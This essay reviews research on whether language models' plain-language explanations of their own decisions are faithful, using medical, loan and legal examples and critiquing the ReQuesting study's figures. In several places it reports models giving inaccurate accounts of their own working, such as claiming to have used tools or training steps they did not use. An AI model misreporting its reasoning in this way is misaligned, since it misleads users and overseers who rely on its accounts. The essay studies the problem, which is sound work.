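# How language models explain their own decisions to non-experts

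## What is a self-explanation, and what would make it true?

A language model is a computer program that produces text, and people increasingly consult such programs about medical, legal and business decisions. A self-explanation is text in which a model describes how or why it produced one of its outputs. Anyone can get one by asking the model, and it comes in everyday words that readers can follow without technical training, but finding out whether it is true is much harder.

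In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave models short descriptions of patients and asked them to predict whether each had heart disease and explain the prediction in detail. One patient was a man between 40 and 50. His chest pain was not the kind that usually signals heart trouble, exercise brought on no angina, and his resting heart trace, blood pressure, cholesterol and blood sugar were all normal. The one ambiguous finding was a flat "ST segment", a feature of the heart trace that can accompany a poor blood supply to the heart. The model predicted no heart disease. According to its explanation, the type of chest pain made disease much less likely, the flat segment meant little by itself, and the man's sex and age kept the risk from being very low. Its list of the five most important factors did not include age.

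A cardiologist can check the medical claims in that text. But the text also contains claims about the model, such as that the type of chest pain pushed it towards "no", and these could be false even if the medicine is correct. Suppose the model receives a second description, identical except for the man's age, and answers "yes". The second description is a counterfactual, a version of an input that differs from the original in some chosen respect. Since only the age changed, age would explain the change in answer, and a true account of the first decision should give it a prominent place.

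### How a model comes to write an explanation

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It runs all the text so far through a very large numerical calculation to get a probability for each token that might come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. This loop produces the answer about the heart patient. When the user asks why, the same loop produces the explanation from text that now includes the patient, the answer and the question. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) describes the content of such an explanation as "a domain-level story, not a mechanism-level trace". The explanation's sentences are about chest pain and arteries, not the numbers that produced the answer.

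Those numbers may still influence what the model writes later. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, points out that nothing guarantees this, since the later computation could use whatever drove the decision or construct a plausible explanation from the answer alone. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, takes the stronger view that a model cannot explain itself even in principle.

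An explanation that a model writes after its answer is called a post-hoc explanation, and reasoning that it writes before the answer is called a chain of thought. Mayne and colleagues used both orders, asking for the answer first in some prompts and the explanation first in others. The order matters because each new token depends on the text before it, so a chain of thought can help produce the answer, while a post-hoc explanation cannot. Even so, a chain of thought may not be a true record of how the model reached its answer, because the model's calculation may favour one answer from the start and the reasoning may merely lead up to it. A model may also write a long chain of thought, then an answer, then a short explanation for the user. That final explanation is post hoc even if it repeats the earlier reasoning.

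Self-explanations also differ in scope. The text about the heart patient is a case explanation because it deals with one particular decision. A user could instead ask how the model assesses heart patients in general, and might get a list of steps: consider the type of chest pain, look at the exercise results, then weigh age and cholesterol. This is a procedure description, a self-explanation that lists the general steps a model says it follows for a kind of task. *Position* (2026), a paper on training models to be consistent with themselves, draws a similar line between statements about a specific pair of inputs (the model would refuse this request but not that one) and statements of a general property, such as being honest. General statements are riskier, since a procedure description can be wrong about many patients, including ones the model has yet to see, even when a case explanation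 is right about one.

Engineers can also explain a model by analysing it, without relying on the model's own account. LIME, a widely used tool, fits a simple model to the complicated one's behaviour around a single input to estimate which words or features counted most. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the model's internal calculations and try to work out what each part does. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why self-explanations are still needed. Tools like LIME need a great deal of computing power on models with hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers, and few people have the expertise to read the findings of mechanistic interpretability. Outside tools can also be wrong, because they reduce an enormous calculation to a short summary that leaves things out.

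### Faithful and plausible

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained that researchers kept confusing two qualities of an explanation. Using terms from earlier work, they called an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its decision. They were writing about language-processing systems in general, and Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, applied the distinction to the explanations that large language models write about themselves.

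An explanation can be faithful, plausible, both, or neither. If a model's prediction changes with the patient's age and its explanation names age as the reason, the explanation is faithful. It is also plausible, because doctors expect age to matter. As an example of a plausible but unfaithful explanation, Agarwal and colleagues imagine a model that predicts epilepsy from medical records. Its explanation cites white blood cell counts and serotonin levels, which sound medically relevant, so a physician reading it has no reason to look further. But the prediction actually depends on the number of days since the patient's last visit or the weekday of the appointment.

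In their example of a faithful but implausible explanation, a student asks for the value of 5!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 5. The model may have memorised the answer, 120. An explanation that reported this would be true but of no use to the student, who needs to see 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. An explanation can also be both unfaithful and implausible. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that, whenever its output is wrong, highlights random punctuation marks as the decisive parts of the input.

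Whether plausibility or faithfulness matters more depends on what the reader wants. The student wants to learn arithmetic and loses little if the model worked differently. The physician is deciding whether to rely on a prediction, so an implausible explanation can be the most valuable kind. If the epilepsy model's explanation had been the weekday, the physician would have rightly rejected the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend and believes that the accompanying explanation reflects the model's reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind here, because legal consequences depend on it.

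Neither word means that the decision was right. A model can misdiagnose a patient and still give a faithful account of how it reached the diagnosis, which may let a doctor catch the mistake.

*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes two ways an explanation can be unfaithful. It is incomplete if it omits factors that influenced the answer, and unsound if it cites factors that did not. In the paper's example, a model compares two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman, each with a line about their personal qualities. If the applicants' sex affected the choice and the explanation mentions only compassion and problem-solving, the explanation is incomplete. If compassion made no difference, it is also unsound.

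Hardly any explanation would pass as perfectly faithful. A few sentences can only approximate a calculation of this size, and Jacovi and Goldberg expect that for any method of explanation, someone will find inputs where its account doesn't match what the model does. They call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and propose judging faithfulness by degree instead, for a given model and task or for a given neighbourhood of similar inputs. A method might be good enough when the task involves film reviews but useless when it is answering questions. That seems the sensible standard for self-explanations too, although it doesn't settle how faithful an explanation must be when the subject is a diagnosis.

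### Non-experts and plain wording

A non-expert, or layperson, here means a reader without training in machine learning. Such a reader may still be a doctor, a lawyer or another specialist, and their expertise affects which explanations they find plausible. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms, which may convince a lay reader but in which a doctor may spot faulty reasoning. Medical knowledge helps the doctor judge whether the stated reasons are good reasons for a diagnosis, but not whether they were the model's reasons.

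Even a reader trained in machine learning could not tell from the text alone whether an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Human judges rate plausibility, whatever they are asked to rate.

Plain wording is a third quality, separate from both. Replacing "ischemia" with "too little blood reaching the heart muscle" lets more people follow the sentence, but if the flat ST segment played no part in the model's answer, the new sentence is as false as the old one. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists two separate requirements. An explanation should be "meaningful", so that its intended readers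 understand it, and have "explanation accuracy", so that it correctly reflects how the system produced its output.

The two requirements can conflict. Phillips and colleagues describe a neuroscience professor who explains a finding in full technical detail to a colleague, in outline to an undergraduate, and in yet another way to friends and parents. The simpler versions leave things out, which is usually harmless because the professor knows the full version and chooses what to omit. Readers of a model's self-explanation cannot assume that the model started from an accurate full version and shortened it.

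Training may widen the gap between how plausible a model's explanations sound and how accurate they are. Developers first train a model on a vast quantity of human writing. They then adjust it through fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for outputs that score well on some measure, often the approval of human raters. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that both the human writing and the raters' approval favour plausible explanations, and that this kind of reinforcement learning may even work against faithful ones. Their suspicion is reasonable, because a rater comparing two explanations of the heart patient's result can tell which is clearer and which is better medicine, but can't tell which is true of the model.

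### Why the tests are indirect

No one can check a self-explanation directly against the model's real reasons, because no one has a list of them. Mayne and colleagues describe true explanations as "not practically observable", and Agarwal and colleagues note that the models are very large and that companies often keep them private. Even with full access, an engineer would find numbers that need interpretation before they can be connected to something like "the patient's age". Eftekharizadeh warns that this interpretation can mislead, because an engineer may be able to read the patient's age from the model's internal state even when age had no effect on the answer.

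Transcripts have the opposite weakness. If age changed the answer but the explanation never mentions it, Eftekharizadeh sees two possibilities: age played no part in the computation that wrote the explanation, or it played a part but did not appear in the text. The transcript looks the same in both cases. The practical result for a patient or doctor is also the same, because the explanation omits something that affected the answer.

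Researchers therefore test what ought to follow if an explanation were faithful. They change the input and see whether the answer moves as the explanation implies, or they check whether someone who has read the explanation can better predict the model's answers to similar cases. Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions underneath the tests of their day:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process.
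- On similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently of the rest.

Jacovi and Goldberg did not endorse all of these, and Herrewijnen and colleagues think that language models break every one. The same model can give different answers to the same question on different runs. Deleting a comma can change an answer, so a model may treat two inputs differently even when they look alike to a person. A model may also keep giving the same answer after a tester removes the words that supposedly decided it, because it falls back on general knowledge. Independence is doubtful even in the heart example. If high cholesterol affected the prediction only for older patients, changing a 45-year-old man's cholesterol would have no effect, and the tester might wrongly conclude that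 cholesterol never affects the prediction.

These are good reasons to be careful with the tests, though some have remedies, such as asking the same question many times. The tests are still useful, but these problems make them better at refuting an explanation than at confirming one. If a model reliably gives opposite answers for two patients who differ only in age, and its explanation leaves age out, the explanation is incomplete. To show that an explanation left out nothing, a tester would have to try every change to the description that might matter, alone and in combination.

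## In what forms can a model be asked to explain itself in plain language?

Some self-explanations are much easier to refute than others, depending largely on what the user asks for. Suppose a bank uses a language model to assess loan applications. One applicant wants $15,000 for a delivery van. She earns $42,000 a year, owes $9,000, started her present job eight months ago and missed two credit card payments last year. The model answers "decline". A bank officer could ask it for an explanation in at least six forms.

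| Form | What the officer could ask | What the model might write |
|---|---|---|
| Free-text reasons | Why did you decline this application? | The missed payments and the short time in her job make repayment uncertain. |
| Important words | Which words in the application mattered most? | "missed two", "eight months", "$9,000" |
| Smallest reversing change | Change as little as possible so that you would approve it. | Replace "missed two payments" with "missed no payments". |
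| Numerical weights | Give each factor a weight, adding up to 100. | Missed payments 45, time in job 25, debt 20, income 10 |
| Rule | What rule do you use for loans like this? | Decline anyone who missed a payment in the past year and has been in their job for less than a year. |
| Numbered steps | What steps do you follow when you assess an application? | 1. Check for missed payments. 2. Compare debt with income. 3. Check time in job. 4. Weigh these against the loan amount. |

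### What each form claims

The free-text answer names two reasons but leaves open how much each counted and whether either would have been enough alone. The applicant can still act on it. If the bank recorded the missed payments by mistake, she can ask for a new decision. The explanation is harder to refute, because if the officer deletes the missed payments and the model still declines, the short time in the job may have been reason enough. The clearest evidence against it would be that an unmentioned fact affected the decision, for instance if the model approves an identical application from a man. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, left free text out of their tests because they could not check it by questioning the model again, and they see no reason to trust it.

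A list of important words is a narrower explanation, covering only which parts of the application the decision depended on. A layperson can scan it for something that shouldn't be there, such as a surname, but has to guess whether each word counted for or against the applicant. Madsen and colleagues made these lists testable by asking the model for the words it could not decide without. They then blanked out those words and asked the original question again, allowing "unknown" as an answer. If the model still gives its old answer, the list left something out. In another version, the model blanked out the words itself. A model could pass that version by blanking out the whole text, which would be faithful but useless, though the researchers did not see this happen.

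When a model names the smallest change that would reverse its decision, it predicts its answer to an altered application, which the officer can submit as a test. In an example from Madsen and colleagues, the model Llama 2 judges a biology graduate unfit for a senior software job. Asked to edit at most five words of the résumé so that the answer becomes yes, it replaces the biology degree with one in computer science. It then answers yes when given the edited résumé in a new conversation, without the earlier request for a yes, which could sway it. This test can show that the edit works, but not that it is the smallest or that nothing else mattered. *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (2024) found that such edits can be highly faithful but need checking one by one. For the applicant, this form of explanation is the most practical of the six if it concerns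 something she can change. She can't undo missed payments, so she might ask what smaller loan the model would approve.

Numerical weights look exact, and an officer could compare them with the bank's lending policy. In the sample reply, missed payments count for nearly twice as much as time in the job. Testing this would require varying each factor across many applications and measuring how much the model's answers change. If changing debt had the largest effect, the weights would be wrong. But if debt matters only for people who have missed payments, it is unclear what its weight of "20" means. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) found that, on financial data, the effects models stated agreed with the measured effects only a little more than half the time.

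A rule covers applicants the model has never evaluated, so a person could use it to guess the outcome before applying. It is also easy to refute, since a single applicant who fits a rule for rejection but is reliably approved would disprove it. *Position* proposes a more forgiving test for rules that a model has supposedly found in scientific data. The test counts how many inputs the rule matches to the model's actual outputs. The rule must also be simpler than the model, because a list with a separate clause for every applicant would score perfectly without explaining anything.

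A procedure description presents the model's decision process as numbered steps, so both the steps and their order can be wrong. A supervisor could spot a missing or forbidden step. A method called ReQuesting tests the steps by having a model follow them and checking whether it reaches the same answers. Vague steps can pass this test, because an instruction such as "Weigh these against the loan amount" is compatible with almost any answer. The order is even harder to check, because a model that looked at debt before missed payments could make exactly the same decisions.

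Published lists of forms are usually shorter than the table above. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) reports three forms of self-explanation: chains of thought, important words and counterfactuals. The table has no separate row for chains of thought because they can consist of free-text reasons or numbered steps.

### Do models pick the words that people would pick?

A list of important words is the easiest form of explanation to compare with human judgement, because people can mark words in the same text. Brandl and Eberle (2024) made this comparison for Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Mixtral in *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in text classification*. The models judged whether short film reviews in English, Danish and Italian were positive or negative, and whether English news articles contained particular signs of forced labour, such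 as excessive overtime. When a model answered correctly, Brandl and Eberle asked it for the words that supported the answer.

The instructions a model is given can greatly change its explanation. In Brandl and Eberle's first attempts, which set no limit on length, models returned about 80% of the words in a film review, whereas people had marked about 30%. Brandl and Eberle therefore capped each list at the number of words people had marked for that review, but Mistral still went over the limit about a third of the time.

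The study measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two selections overlap no more than chance would predict and 1 when they are identical. On English reviews, three of the models scored between 0.53 and 0.60 against the human selections, while Mixtral scored 0.32 to 0.35. Llama 3.1 did about as well in Danish and Italian (0.54 to 0.59), but the other models mostly did worse than in English. On the news articles, agreement was 0.24 to 0.44 for physical and sexual violence, where words like "harassment" are easy to find, but only 0.06 to 0.16 for abuse of vulnerability, which is harder to link to particular words.

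Brandl and Eberle also ran layer-wise relevance propagation, an outside tool that traces an answer back through the model's calculation and scores how much each word contributed. Its selections barely agreed with the human ones, so the models' own lists were more plausible than the tool's. To compare faithfulness, they hid the selected words and measured how far the model's confidence in the correct answer fell. The drop was similar whether the words came from the model, the tool or the human annotators.

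The study concludes that self-explanations are good explanations for this kind of task. But doing well on this test is a weak sign of self-knowledge, because hiding the words chosen by human annotators, who knew nothing about these models, did as much damage as hiding the models' own choices. A model could do equally well by picking words that anyone would see as positive or negative. The study also leaves out wrong answers, where an explanation might be most useful. The tool often gave the most credit to words in the task instructions, which the models could not name because they had to choose from the review or article.

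### How the wording of the request shapes the explanation

Two prompts in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) differ mainly in whether the answer comes before or after the explanation. One tells the model to think step by step and then give its answer. The other asks for the answer first, then a three-step explanation with one sentence per step. Both can produce orderly reasoning steps, and a reader who sees only those steps could not tell whether the answer came before or after them. *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) tested both orders with ChatGPT on film reviews and found neither clearly more faithful.

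Another risk of asking afterwards is that the answer in the prompt may not be the model's own. In Eftekharizadeh's experiment, every explanation prompt presented the answer that an earlier hint had suggested. The model had sometimes chosen a different answer, so it had to explain one it never gave. The same could happen at the bank if the officer overrules an "approve" and then asks the model why it declined the loan. The reply may contain sensible reasons for a decision the model did not make.

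Assigning a role seems to matter less. Madsen and colleagues compared neutral questions with versions that asked what "you" would say and what "a human" would say. They thought "you" might help if the model could draw on knowledge of itself, but the wording made little difference to the faithfulness of Llama 2's explanations. Llama 2 is just one fairly old model, and newer ones may respond differently, but a user has no reason to assume that adding "you" gets a more personal account.

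A fixed format can limit what an explanation contains. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) includes a prompt that requires an answer and one to three sentences of explanation, based only on the supplied text. This keeps the reply short and on topic. But if a loan model's answer depended partly on general beliefs about delivery drivers, an explanation restricted to the supplied text could not mention them.

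Extra guidance can also make an explanation look better while making it less faithful. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested a prompt that had models pick out evidence-like words before editing a text to reverse their answer. The edits became smaller and closer to what people would choose, but less faithful. The study attributes this to the edits following the structure of the prompt rather than whatever had driven the model's decision. An officer who sees only the finished edits would probably prefer the less faithful ones.

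### Asking for a reading level

Users can also ask for an explanation suited to a particular reader. In *Free-text Rationale Generation under Readability Level Control*, Hsu, Feldhus and Hakimov (2024) told four models to explain their answers in three sentences to a sixth-grade, middle-school, high-school or college student. The tasks included checking health claims and detecting hate speech. They scored the explanations with standard readability formulas, which estimate difficulty from features such as word and sentence length.

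The models complied only partly. Explanations for younger readers tended to be simpler, but the four levels differed less than the request implied, and many individual explanations were not simpler for younger readers. The models' answers to the underlying questions stayed much the same, as a user would want, since asking for simpler words shouldn't change a loan decision.

Five people then rated 200 of the hate-speech explanations. They identified the requested level 23.7% of the time, slightly less than the 25% expected from guessing among four levels. Hsu and colleagues report that readers most often perceived the text as high-school level and favoured that level. This preference looks weak, because average coherence scores for the four requested levels ranged only from 2.94 to 3.03 on a four-point scale, with middle school slightly ahead, and the raters agreed very little with one another.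 All five had a background in computational linguistics or machine learning, so non-experts may have different preferences.

Later work with a wider range of readers also found weak results from prompting alone. *ELI-Why* (2025) had GPT-4 answer general "why" questions for readers with elementary, high-school or graduate education. Fitting text to a reader is the same problem when a model explains itself, although GPT-4 was not doing so here. The three versions often overlapped in difficulty, and readers found them about 20% less informative than explanations that laypeople had put together. The gap was widest for high-school and graduate readers.

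### When another tool supplies the reasons

A language model can also explain a decision that another model made. *Explingo* (Zytek, Pido and colleagues, 2024) describes an MIT system that works this way. A conventional prediction model estimates, say, the price of a house, and a tool called SHAP calculates how much each fact about the house raised or lowered the estimate. A language model, GPT-4o, then puts these numbers into words, for example that 2,090 square feet of living space added about $16,400. According to MIT News' *Enabling AI to explain its predictions in plain language*, Zytek separates these steps because a language model has fewer chances to introduce errors if it handles only the wording.

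In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two conventional models to predict loan defaults and asked three language models which factors mattered most to the predictions. When the prompt included the correct ranking, the language models copied it with one mistake in 3,000 attempts, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "past 2 months" instead of "past 2 years" in a factor's name. Without the ranking or any worked examples, they named on average fewer than one of the top four factors. Because the language models were explaining separate models, the experiment doesn't directly test how well they can explain their own decisions, but it does show that they name the factors more accurately when they have a correct ranking to copy.

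However, copying a list is easier than writing good prose. Zytek and colleagues used a second GPT-4o prompt to grade the stories, with scores rescaled to 0–4. Without a sample of the desired style in the writing prompt, the stories scored 4.0 for accuracy but only 2.5 for fluency, meaning how well they matched that style. Including one handwritten sample raised fluency to 3.6 but lowered accuracy to 3.3. Adding three more samples that had already passed the automatic grader raised accuracy to 3.8.

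The grader makes mistakes too. It matched human judgements of accuracy on 96% of a 50-item test, but later rejected a correct sentence about a poisonous mushroom. It also marked down stories with phrases like "the larger file size", perhaps because neither it nor the writer had other file sizes for comparison. These accuracy scores measure how well a story matches the SHAP numbers, so a perfect score would not show that the numbers describe the prediction model correctly.

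A smoother story can also add claims that the numbers do not support. Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, argue that readers need a connected account of cause and effect, not a list of factors. In their example of a 22-year-old applicant for a car loan, the model "starts by looking at" the amount requested, and then her age lowers the assessment. This is easier to follow than a list of five numbers, but SHAP's numbers contain no order of events, so they do not support the claim that the model looked at the amount first.

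*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) reports a much worse failure with Phi-2, a small language model. A 34-year-old applicant earning $92,000 wanted to borrow $92,000 for a business venture, and the prediction model put the risk of default at 94%. Phi-2 wrote that the applicant's age, income and business plan all raised the risk, but according to the numbers, all three lowered it. Phi-2 also left out the size of the loan, which had by far the largest effect. This is a single case, so it doesn't show how often Phi-2 fails. Pratama and Tseng suspect that Phi-2 relied on common beliefs about credit, such as that young borrowers are risky.

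Software could have caught all of those errors by comparing the story with the numbers. Pratama and Tseng propose three checks: that each factor in the story was in the material supplied, that its direction is right, and that the story includes the most important factor. A self-explanation comes with no such material to check it against.

The numbers can be wrong or incomplete too. On the same loan data, the factor LIME ranked first ranked eleventh in SHAP. The four factors Phi-2 received made up, on average, only 72% of the total effect SHAP measured. The numbers are also not enough to answer every question. In a sample conversation from *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025), a rejected applicant asks what would happen with a higher income. Answering reliably would require running the loan model again.

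An explanation can mislead even when it matches accurate numbers. In Pratama and Tseng's data, a past default barely counts as a factor in the prediction, because the lender has already used it to set the applicant's loan grade, and the prediction model relies on the grade. An applicant could receive an accurate explanation of the model and never learn that an old default had counted against them.

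## Does a model reach the same answers when it follows its own description?

In *Can LLMs faithfully generate their layperson-understandable “self”?* (2024), Das, Mishra and colleagues introduced ReQuesting, in which a model redoes a task by following its own stated steps. They tried it on legal, financial and medical tasks with Gemini 1.0 Pro and Llama 3 70B. They concluded that the models could describe their own working reasonably faithfully and in terms a layperson would understand, but the paper's figures support a much weaker claim.

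### From answers to steps and back

The first prompt gives the model its task. One legal task was to name which of 18 statutes applied to a case from the Supreme Court of India. The model received the facts of the case and the title and description of each statute. In one case, a man fired a homemade pistol and hit someone in the stomach, and the correct answers were the sections of the Indian Penal Code on murder and attempted murder.

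The second prompt asks for the procedure: "What steps did you follow to arrive at these statutes at the end?" Das and colleagues added requests such as "Make these steps more deterministic." Gemini's description, slightly shortened, had five steps:

1. Read the facts and identify the key legal issues.
2. Identify the relevant area of law.
3. Research the relevant statutes.
4. Decide which statutes apply, considering the elements of the offence, the defences and the penalties.
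5. Determine the strength of the evidence.

Gemini added that step 3 "may involve using a legal database or consulting with a legal professional". It had done neither, and didn't need to, because the prompt contained all 18 statutes. In a worked example below the list, Gemini wrote that step 5 was unnecessary for this task. The list fairly describes how a junior lawyer might work. Llama's version stayed closer to the task, with steps to pick out the actions, weapons and injuries, compare them with the statute descriptions, and rank the matches.

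The third prompt repeats the task with the steps pasted in. It includes the line "You are a bot who strictly follows steps" and an instruction, in capitals, not to use any other algorithm. Das and colleagues then compared the new answers with the original ones.

They did the same for four other tasks. The models judged whether the facts of a case before the European Court of Human Rights showed a violation, predicted from two days of tweets whether a share price would rise or fall, sorted Reddit posts into five types of mental health problem, and graded posts by severity of depression. Some of Gemini's descriptions were untrue. For share prices, it wrote that it had used VADER, a program that scores the emotional tone of social media posts, though the prompt contained only instructions and tweets. For both mental health tasks, its steps included training a separate classifier on labelled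 posts, which it could not have done within a single reply.

### Two measures of agreement

Both measures compare the first run with the second, one by overall score and the other by individual answers. The overall score is macro F1, which is based on precision and recall. For each possible answer, precision is the proportion of times the model was right when it gave that answer, and recall is the proportion of times it gave that answer when it should have. F1 is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Macro F1 is the average F1 over all possible answers, so a rare answer counts as much as a common one.

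Das and colleagues give an example with six cases, which could be human rights cases where "yes" means a violation:

| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Case 5 | Case 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| First run | no | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Second run | no | no | no | yes | yes | no |

In each run, the model answers "yes" twice and is right once, finding one of the three violations, so the F1 for "yes" is 0.40. It answers "no" four times and is right twice, identifying two of the three cases without a violation, so the F1 for "no" is 0.57. Macro F1, the average of the two, is 0.49 in both runs.

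The performance reproduction ratio (PerRR) is 100 minus the percentage by which macro F1 changed from the first run. Here it is 100, even though the answers to cases 4 and 6 differ between runs. Of the 64 possible ways to answer six yes-or-no questions, 18 give this score. Das and colleagues therefore added a stricter measure.

That measure, the prediction reproduction ratio or PreRR, averages the Jaccard overlap across cases. Jaccard overlap is the number of answers that two sets share, divided by the number of distinct answers in the two sets combined. If the first run produces murder and attempted murder, and the second produces both of those and rioting, the overlap is two out of three, or 0.67. When each run produces a single answer per case, the overlap is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't, so PreRR is the share of cases with matching answers, which is also 0.67 in the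 six-case example.

### What the figures show

The statute task had 45 cases and the human rights task 2,377. Das and colleagues give no case counts for the finance and health tasks. The table shows each model's results when it followed its own steps.

| Task | Model | Macro F1, first run | Macro F1, own steps | PerRR | PreRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian statutes | Gemini | 0.29 | 0.30 | 98.1 | 0.52 |
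| | Llama | 0.33 | 0.30 | 91.4 | 0.61 |
| Human rights | Gemini | 0.42 | 0.39 | 92.0 | 0.96 |
| | Llama | 0.41 | 0.43 | 95.9 | 0.96 |
| Apple shares | Gemini | 0.44 | 0.48 | 90.9 | 0.65 |
| | Llama | 0.41 | 0.38 | 92.7 | 0.94 |
| Google shares | Gemini | 0.45 | 0.46 | 97.8 | 0.55 |
| | Llama | 0.37 | 0.35 | 94.6 | 0.97 |
| Microsoft shares | Gemini | 0.42 | 0.51 | 78.6 | 0.51 |
| | Llama | 0.41 | 0.37 | 90.2 | 0.50 |
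| Amazon shares | Gemini | 0.47 | 0.49 | 95.7 | 0.49 |
| | Llama | 0.43 | 0.37 | 86.0 | 0.50 |
| Reddit mental health | Gemini | 0.64 | 0.58 | 90.5 | 0.62 |
| | Llama | 0.58 | 0.61 | 94.0 | 0.70 |
| Depression severity | Gemini | 0.29 | 0.28 | 97.5 | 0.67 |
| | Llama | 0.30 | 0.30 | 98.7 | 0.99 |

A few PerRR values here differ from the published ones, which seem to divide by the wrong score. For Gemini on Microsoft shares, the published 82 comes from dividing the change by the second score, 0.51. Dividing by the first, as the formula requires, gives 78.6. The same error turns 94.0 into 94.34 for Llama on the Reddit mental health posts and slightly raises Gemini's ratios for Google and Amazon, but these differences are too small to matter.

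On statutes, Gemini's overall scores match at 98%, but the statutes it named overlap by only 0.52. A lawyer who used the procedure to reconstruct Gemini's answer to a particular case would often be wrong. The Microsoft and Amazon results are worse, because random guessing would also produce agreement about half the time. Das and colleagues acknowledge that individual predictions often differ considerably even when overall performance is similar, but they treat the high PerRR values as a sign of faithfulness.

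Overlap was much higher on the human rights task, at 0.96 for both large models, but their macro F1 scores were low. Legal-BERT, a much smaller model that Das and colleagues fine-tuned for the task, scored 0.83, about twice as high as either. A model that gives nearly everyone the same answer can be perfectly consistent and still have a low macro F1.

Suppose that a share *p* of the cases are violations and a model answers "violation" every time. For that answer its precision is *p* and its recall is 1, so its F1 is 2*p*/(1 + *p*). Its F1 for "no violation" is 0, because it never gives that answer. Macro F1 is the average of the two:

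macro F1 = *p*/(1 + *p*)

*Neural Legal Judgment Prediction in English* (Chalkidis, Androutsopoulos and Aletras, 2019) describes the collection the cases come from. In its test set, 66% of cases were violations, so a model that always answered "violation" would score 0.66/1.66, or about 0.40. The four human rights scores in the table range from 0.39 to 0.43.

Nearly constant answers would also explain the overlap. A model that ignored the facts and answered "violation" in a random 98% of cases would agree with a second such run on 96% of cases, and would score about 0.41. This explanation is likely but unproven, because Das and colleagues do not report how often each model gave each answer, and the share of violations among their 2,377 cases may not be exactly 66%. Still, the possibility makes an overlap of 0.96 on this task weak evidence about the steps. Llama's overlap of 0.97 on Google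 shares has the same problem, since its scores there were 0.37 and 0.35, close to the 0.33 that a constant answer would score if the price rose half the time.

### Can a false description pass?

Das and colleagues reason that two processes are comparable if they produce comparable results under the same conditions. They caution that their method "does not imply the LLM explicitly uses this abstract algorithm". They use "faithful" to mean only that the steps lead to similar results, which is weaker than the usual meaning.

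In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the calculations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by Anthropic. To add 36 and 59, the model combined a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit. When the researchers asked how it had reached 95, it described the method taught in schools of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. That description would easily pass ReQuesting because carrying the 1 gives the right total, but the model did not find the answer that way.

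An extra experiment by Das and colleagues suggests that a model doesn't always follow the steps it is given, which the test also assumes it does. Gemini wrote its statute procedure as a short Python program, and a prompt then told it to work through the program itself without running the code. Its macro F1 matched the first run exactly, for a PerRR of 100, and the overlap was 0.61. But the program keeps a statute only if a whole line of the case facts appears word for word in the statute's description. That would hardly ever happen, so a computer running the program would return an empty list for nearly every case. Gemini must have chosen the statutes some other way, and must have done the same on the health tasks, where it matched about two-thirds of its first answers while supposedly training a classifier.

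Checking a model's intermediate steps as well as its answer can show whether it followed the rule. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, gave Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized model that anyone can download, a rule for adding two numbers digit by digit and asked for every intermediate result as well as the sum. With five-digit numbers, the model got 90 of 100 sums right, but only 24 of those came from executing the rule correctly. Das and colleagues could not make this check on the health tasks because their third prompt told the models that no explanation was needed.

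If a model reaches different answers when it follows its own description, the description may still be true, because the model may be bad at following correct steps. Barman and colleagues had models write a general formula for a school maths problem and then use it on a similar problem with new numbers. Qwen3-8B, a smaller model, solved 90.2% of the new problems directly but only 72.0% with its own formula. Qwen3-32B solved 91.6% directly and 86.9% with its own formula. Using a correct formula it had written, Qwen3-32B solved 181 of 191 new problems with ordinary numbers but only 90 of 191 with the most demanding ones.

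### The missing comparisons

The simplest control would be to run the first prompt twice, without any steps. Without this control, the overlap of 0.52 between Gemini's statute answers is hard to interpret. If a plain repeat also gave 0.52, following the steps made no measurable difference. If it gave 0.95, the steps changed the answers a great deal, and the description was probably wrong or too vague to follow. For the health tasks, Das and colleagues report no significant difference in performance across repeated runs, but they give no numbers and do not say whether individual answers changed.

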